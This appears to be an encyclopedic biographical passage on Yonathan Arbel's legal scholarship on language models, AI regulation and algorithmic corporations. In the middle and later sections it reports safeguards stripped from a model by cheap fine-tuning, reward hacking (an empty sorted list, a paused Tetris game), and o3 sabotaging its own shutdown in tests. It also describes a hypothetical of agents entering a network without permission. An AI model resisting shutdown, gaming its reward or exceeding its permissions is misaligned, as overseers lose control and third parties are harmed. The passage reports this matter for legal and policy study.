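Arbel and Hoffman then tested how far the result extends. Across 119 commercial contracts from filings with the US securities regulator, the models were right 87% of the time. They scored about 94% when the hidden clause followed the usual practice or legal rule, but only 60% when the clause reversed that practice or rule. In another set of 145 contracts, the models had to say which side should win a dispute. On the disputes that other models had mostly got wrong without the contract, seeing the text raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, just below the 50% expected from guessing.

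In the bottle case, the models often recognised that the tea company had to pay for surplus bottles made based on its forecast. But in all 84 runs where they answered that question correctly, they got a second question about the price wrong, usually by choosing the price printed elsewhere in the contract.

The experiment partly answers Sobel, Grimmelmann and Stein, since it measures accuracy against a term the parties actually agreed on. It is weaker evidence about gaps that nobody discussed or that the parties left open because they couldn't agree. Arbel and Hoffman concede that there may be no shared intention to recover when the parties disagreed. The experiment also doesn't cover disputes about words in the contract, such as "a Petition" in the Famiglio case.

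### What would a reasonable person think?

Many legal rules depend on what a reasonable person would do, expect or understand, and judges often have to guess. *Generative Interpretation* discusses a fertiliser company's burglary insurance policy that paid only if the burglar left visible marks of force. A skilled burglar took $50,000 worth of goods and left only tyre tracks in the mud. The Iowa Supreme Court held that no policyholder would reasonably expect such a limit. When Arbel and Hoffman asked GPT-4, it gave an 80% likelihood that most policyholders would expect to need physical evidence of forced entry. They had no survey of policyholders to check either answer against.

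In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (first titled *The Silicon Reasonable Person*), Arbel (2025) compared language models directly with people. He repeated three published experiments on negligence, consent and contracts, using language models in place of the human subjects, and collected about 10,000 simulated judgments.

A model might give the expected answer because its training data included legal textbooks, or because the wording of the question reveals what the researcher wants. Arbel therefore randomly assigned different versions of the scenario and ran each judgment in a new session with no memory of the others, so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. He also used scenarios unlikely to appear in the models' training data.

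In judging negligence, both the human subjects and the models gave more weight to whether the person had behaved as others normally do than to how the cost of a precaution compared with the harm it would prevent. Law textbooks often explain negligence through that comparison of cost and harm.

In the consent study, people thought that a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than other lies did, even lies that mattered more to the victim's decision. Suppose a surgeon lies to one patient about an operation's success rate and to another about which operation she is getting, and both agree. On this view, the first patient has consented more fully, even if she would have refused had she known the truth. The models' answers followed the same pattern. In the contract study, both people and models rated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair.

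Arbel found that the models were better at identifying which facts matter to people than at estimating how much each fact matters. They overestimated some effects and underestimated others. This may partly explain why his results look better than those of Purushothama and colleagues. A model can respond to a change in the facts in the same direction as people do and still predict poorly how many people would call a particular act careless.

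He proposes that judges use the method as they would use a dictionary, and explain themselves when they depart from what ordinary people seem to think. Regulators could use it to test a warning label before paying for a survey, and a litigant who can't afford a mock jury could get a rough substitute. A regulator choosing between two labels may only need to know which one people understand better, but a judge deciding whether most customers would have noticed a fee needs to know the actual proportion. Arbel's results give less reason to trust the models for that.

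## Governing AI systems, and his present posts

While Arbel was testing language models as readers of contracts, he began to ask how law should control the models. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Matthew Tokson and Albert Lin argue that governments should regulate AI as a technology, not only its separate uses in fields such as hiring or lending. Tokson, of the University of Utah, has written on privacy. Lin, of the University of California, Davis, studies environmental law and new technologies.

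### Regulating the technology

Their opening example is an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Meta had spent about $5 million training a language model with safeguards that made it refuse to help someone acquire the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers removed the safeguards with about $200 of further training, and the model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the virus. Arbel and his co-authors acknowledge that getting instructions isn't the hardest part of making a biological weapon. But a developer has little control over a model that other people can alter.

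They name several traits that set AI apart from earlier technologies. Models pick up skills that nobody programmed into them, and even their developers can't fully explain how they work. Models can increasingly act on their own, through the internet or connected machines. They are also easy to copy. One leading open model of 2023 took up about 140 gigabytes, which a home connection could download in a little over an hour.

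Some of the harms are already here. A hiring model trained on a company's past decisions will tend to repeat any discrimination in them. If the law forbids using race, the model can get much of the same information from postcodes, and if it forbids postcodes, from income and occupation. AI also makes fraud easier, because a swindler no longer has to spend much time on each victim. Arbel and his co-authors worry that people who can't trust a familiar voice on the telephone may become wary of strangers and friends alike.

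The article also discusses the alignment problem, which is the unsolved challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In one experiment, a program told to improve a sorting tool made the tool return an empty list, which is always in order. Another program, rewarded for lasting as long as possible at Tetris, paused the game forever. The article compares the difficulty to that of writing a complete contract. A complete contract to paint a house white would have to tell the painter not to paint the windows, the floor or the cat. Human painters already know this, and a court can later fill a gap in their contract. An AI system may lack the painter's common sense and may act long before any court is involved.

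The three authors did not think a large-scale calamity likely. They argue for precaution because of uncertainty, relying in particular on "maximin", the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that unregulated AI could leave society 100 points better off or 1,000 points worse off, while regulated AI could leave it 60 points better off or 50 points worse off. Maximin favours regulation whatever the odds. But if the bad outcome had one chance in 10,000 under either policy, regulation would leave society about 40 points worse off on average.

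They reply that nobody knows the odds, and that later gains can't make up for human extinction. They also expect regulation to prevent some harms without losing most of the benefits. But maximin gives less guidance if slowing AI could also lead to catastrophe, for example by delaying a defence against a pandemic. Arbel and his co-authors would relax the rules in such an emergency. They recognise the objection that it might then be too late to develop the defence, but answer that a small gain in preparedness can't justify having no regulation.

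### Licences, lawsuits and treaties

Arbel and his co-authors mainly propose that a company should need a regulator's approval to develop a new AI system or to apply one in a new context. The review would cover the system's design, goals, training, testing and release. They cite a coding error at OpenAI, which they would treat as a major accident. The error reversed the reward during a training run, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that people had been told to rate lowest. The researchers noticed only when they woke up.

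Licences would let regulators allow valuable, low-risk uses and refuse dangerous ones. Arbel and his co-authors single out systems that improve themselves as candidates for strict rules or a ban, and urge caution about publishing models for anyone to download. They also suggest requiring companies that build more capable AI to invest in alignment research.

Lawsuits would supplement the licences. An injured person can often bring a problem to public attention faster than a legislature can respond, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to test their products. The article cites proposals for strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. It also recommends that courts keep sensitive technical details out of public filings, though this could make lawsuits less effective at alerting the public.

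Arbel and his co-authors respond to critics who fear that American regulation would let other countries take the lead in AI. They argue that China and the European Union had already done more to regulate AI than the United States, and that every country benefits from AI systems that stay under control. They also discuss forms of international cooperation, including shared standards, non-binding commitments and treaties.

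IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, raised a more basic objection at a Senate hearing in 2023, where she said Congress should regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same model can suggest recipes and screen job applicants, and only the second use needs strict rules. The law usually regulates how people use a technology, for instance by setting speed limits for drivers and banning guns on school property.

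The article gives four answers. Some risks come from the technology itself and arise wherever people use it. Separate laws for every use would be slow to pass and leave gaps. Developers can't ensure that others will use a general-purpose model as intended. And new harms may appear before lawmakers have thought of them.

The third answer is the most convincing, because a law on uses is hard to enforce against an anonymous person with a downloaded model. It is weaker for hiring, where the employer is easy to find and the discrimination depends on how the employer uses the model. The fourth answer also creates a difficulty for the authors' own plan, because abilities that surprise a model's builders may surprise the inspectors too. Arbel and his co-authors accept that some rules should target particular uses, so they disagree with IBM about whether such rules are enough.

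They also argue that lawmakers need not choose between addressing the present harms of AI and its possible catastrophes, a theme of *The False Choice*, their essay for the legal website Lawfare. They suggest that a licensing agency set up to catch discriminatory systems could later examine more dangerous ones, and that people worried about extinction and people worried about privacy could both support it. This is a plausible account of how to pass a law, but the agency would still have to divide a limited number of inspectors between looking for bias and looking for biological weapons.

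### A field and its institutions

Arbel also wrote *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (2024) for Lawfare with other law professors, including Tokson and Peter Salib of the University of Houston. It sets out a research agenda for legal scholars on how law could help make advanced AI safe. Computer scientists had dominated the study of AI safety.

Arbel was by then directing an AI initiative at Alabama. According to the University of Alabama School of Law's *AI Legal Studies* page, the initiative organises research and teaching on AI and the legal system, with a focus on AI safety. He also co-founded the Center for Law & AI Risk (CLAIR), where he and Salib are executive co-directors.

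### Which AI did it?

Arbel and Salib then worked with Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. In *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), they imagine a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults another company's model. Small open-source agents inspect nearby routers and get advice from MeshBoost, a mapping service.

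Three months later, FBI agents arrive. The home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and the surviving systems all deny fault. Nobody can identify the agent that approved the connection.

Even counting the agents involved is hard. The assistant and its copies started out identical, but each had its own task and memory. Agents built on different models can work so closely together that they behave like one. An agent can also change gradually, as its developer updates the model and it accumulates memories, until little of the original remains.

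The article divides the problem into thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI agent's action to the human or company accountable for it. Banks establish a similar link when they check who owns an account. Thick identity distinguishes one AI agent from others as a lasting unit with stable goals of its own.

Thick identity matters because the person in charge can't always prevent harm. A shop whose worker attacks a customer may owe damages if it hired or supervised him carelessly. But the worker knows his own plans and can most easily stop himself, so the law punishes him too. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib want the law to influence AI agents directly, as it does the worker. They claim only that the agents pursue goals and adjust when an action becomes less worthwhile, not that the agents are conscious or feel fear.

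The penalty has to reach the right agent. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for everything Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either one succeeds, Anna will confess while Betty carries on. In that case, the law has to treat the two as one and punish both.

### One intrusion, step by step

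The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a registered company owned by humans and run by AI systems. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Here is how the scheme might handle a version of the internet case, with some invented figures:

1. The householder registers an A-corp, discloses that he owns it, and puts in $5,000. The assistant receives a private digital key, which lets it sign contracts and spend money in the company's name. A public registry holds a matching key that anyone can use to check the signature.
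2. The assistant gives its copies "tokens", which carry limited permissions. One copy may look at the network settings but not change them. Another may spend up to $100.
3. The second copy pays MeshBoost $60 for a faster route. MeshBoost checks the token against the registry and keeps a record.
4. The route runs through the contractor's network. When the contractor finds out, investigators trace the payment to the token, the token to the key, and the key to the A-corp and its owner. It makes no difference that the copy has since disappeared.
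5. The contractor sues and wins $20,000. The A-corp can't argue that a copy exceeded its instructions, because the law treats everything done with its credentials as its own act. The contractor takes the $4,940 that the company has left.

The owner would normally not owe the remaining $15,060, because A-corps would have limited liability, like ordinary companies. A court could make him pay if he had ordered the intrusion, mixed his own money with the company's, or given it too little capital. MeshBoost's agents would need an A-corp as well, so the contractor might have a second company to sue.

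The technology for this already exists. Web browsers use similar keys to check billions of connections, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that people govern partly through software. But the trail in this example starts with a payment. If the agents had found the route themselves and got into the contractor's router with a default password, they would have had no reason to show a token. Investigators could still trace the connection to the house, but an agent running on rented computers abroad might leave much less evidence.

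Arbel, Goldstein and Salib accept that voluntary registration won't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer may prefer an unregistered agent. They would eventually require AI agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check their credentials. A business that didn't check could share liability for harm the agent caused. This would make it harder for unregistered agents to buy services from legitimate firms, though not from criminals.

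### Would coherent A-corps survive?

The A-corp handles thin identity mostly through record-keeping, but its answer to thick identity depends on a prediction about how AI agents will behave. Whatever an agent's goal, it needs money and computing power to reach it. An agent that holds an A-corp's key therefore has a reason to give wide powers only to agents that share its goals, and narrow ones to the rest. If it gives wide powers to the wrong agents, they will waste the company's money or get it sued. Badly managed A-corps will run out of money and computing power, so those that survive should behave as a single agent with coherent goals.

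Such a company would obey the law when breaking it costs more than complying. Suppose an illegal shortcut saves an A-corp $200 but carries a one-in-twenty chance of a $10,000 judgment. If the A-corp can pay in full, the shortcut costs it $500 on average, so it should refuse. If it owns only $1,000, the expected cost is $50, so the shortcut is profitable. This is the problem of the judgment-proof wrongdoer, which also appears in Arbel's early work on enforcement. The article relies on courts to pursue owners who put in too little capital, and on customers to avoid such companies, but sets no minimum capital requirement.

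The company's assets ultimately belong to its human owner, who can take them out as dividends. If the AI gets nothing from the company's success, seizing those assets may not interfere with the AI's goals at all. The paper recognises this in a footnote and suggests that an owner might pay a successful AI a kind of salary by letting it spend some of the money on its own aims. But many owners would presumably prefer to keep the money, and some of the AI's aims might be ones that nobody should fund.

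Copying poses a further difficulty because the same model could run thousands of A-corps with different owners. If its copies share a goal, shutting down one company leaves the copies in other companies free to pursue it. Arbel and colleagues say their scheme can govern agents that care about their copies as long as the copies belong to the same A-corp, but nothing in the plan keeps the copies in one A-corp.

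They cite some evidence that the issue is real. In tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told the computer held their only copy. This suggests some models treat the survival of a copy as a partial substitute for their own, but the effect was fairly small, and other changes in wording also affected the models' behaviour.

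*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning from two researchers, who fear that AI-run companies could enjoy corporate rights and escape accountability by cloning themselves. An A-corp expecting to lose a lawsuit might move its money to a new company run by a copy. Arbel and his co-authors expect the cost of registering and funding each new company to discourage this. They also want courts to be strict with owners who do it. Those measures would help most when the owner has money and is within the courts' reach.

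Even if the prediction is right, selection takes time. Human companies with feuding managers can last for years, particularly if an owner keeps putting in money, and their victims suffer in the meantime. Selection also favours companies that stay solvent, including those whose crimes go undetected. The article names two other important objections but doesn't address them in its section of replies: criminals could switch identities, and a single act could be catastrophic. The second is a problem because the prospect of losing every asset doesn't deter an agent that needs to act only once.

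The argument that coherent A-corps will survive is therefore plausible for long-lived companies that depend on repeat business, own enough to pay for the harm they cause, and let their AI managers benefit from success. It is much weaker for companies that an owner can cheaply create and abandon.

### Should an AI run a legal person?

Companies have been legal persons for centuries, but people make their decisions. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that AI would be different, because it could make the decisions itself. In *Crossed Wires*, a newspaper column on AI personhood, Boykey Sidley (2026) asks how a legal system designed for humans can hold such AI responsible. Lynn LoPucki, a scholar of business law, argued in 2018 for banning companies run by algorithms, which he expected to be useful mostly for crime.

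Like Harari, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib start from the fact that AI agents already make decisions that no human reviews. Unlike him, they argue that the law therefore needs some way to impose consequences on those agents. The A-corp would always have a human owner listed on a public register, unlike the anonymous companies that many American states now permit.

A related fear is that successful A-corps would gradually take over the economy. The authors reply that AI will produce great wealth in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the proceeds. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries. The tax would work only if governments remained willing and able to collect it from companies that might by then be among the richest in the country.

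Arbel has since worked on the taxation of AI with Mirit Eyal-Cohen, a tax scholar at Alabama. He and Alberto Lopez, who also teaches there, have written about what should happen to a person's AI after the person dies.

### Miami and Alabama

The University of Miami School of Law announced Arbel's arrival in September 2026 under the headline *Professor Yonathan Arbel: Bridging private law, AI governance, and the future of legal practice*. The school's *Miami Law faculty at the forefront of AI governance*, dated 25 September 2026, drew attention to a magazine feature on three of the school's professors, including Arbel.

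In October the school held a roundtable on A-corps. Beiley (2026) reports on the school's news site that it brought together scholars of corporate and commercial law, governance and bankruptcy. Bankruptcy is relevant because much of the scheme depends on what happens when an A-corp can't pay.

On 22 November, however, the University of Alabama School of Law still listed Arbel as Rose Professor and director of its AI Legal Studies Initiative, and its page did not mention Miami. He may hold posts at both schools for a time, or Alabama may not have updated its website. The page also listed him as a co-director of CLAIR and a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). LawAI's own page, *Prof Yonathan A. Arbel*, lists him as a Senior Research Affiliate.
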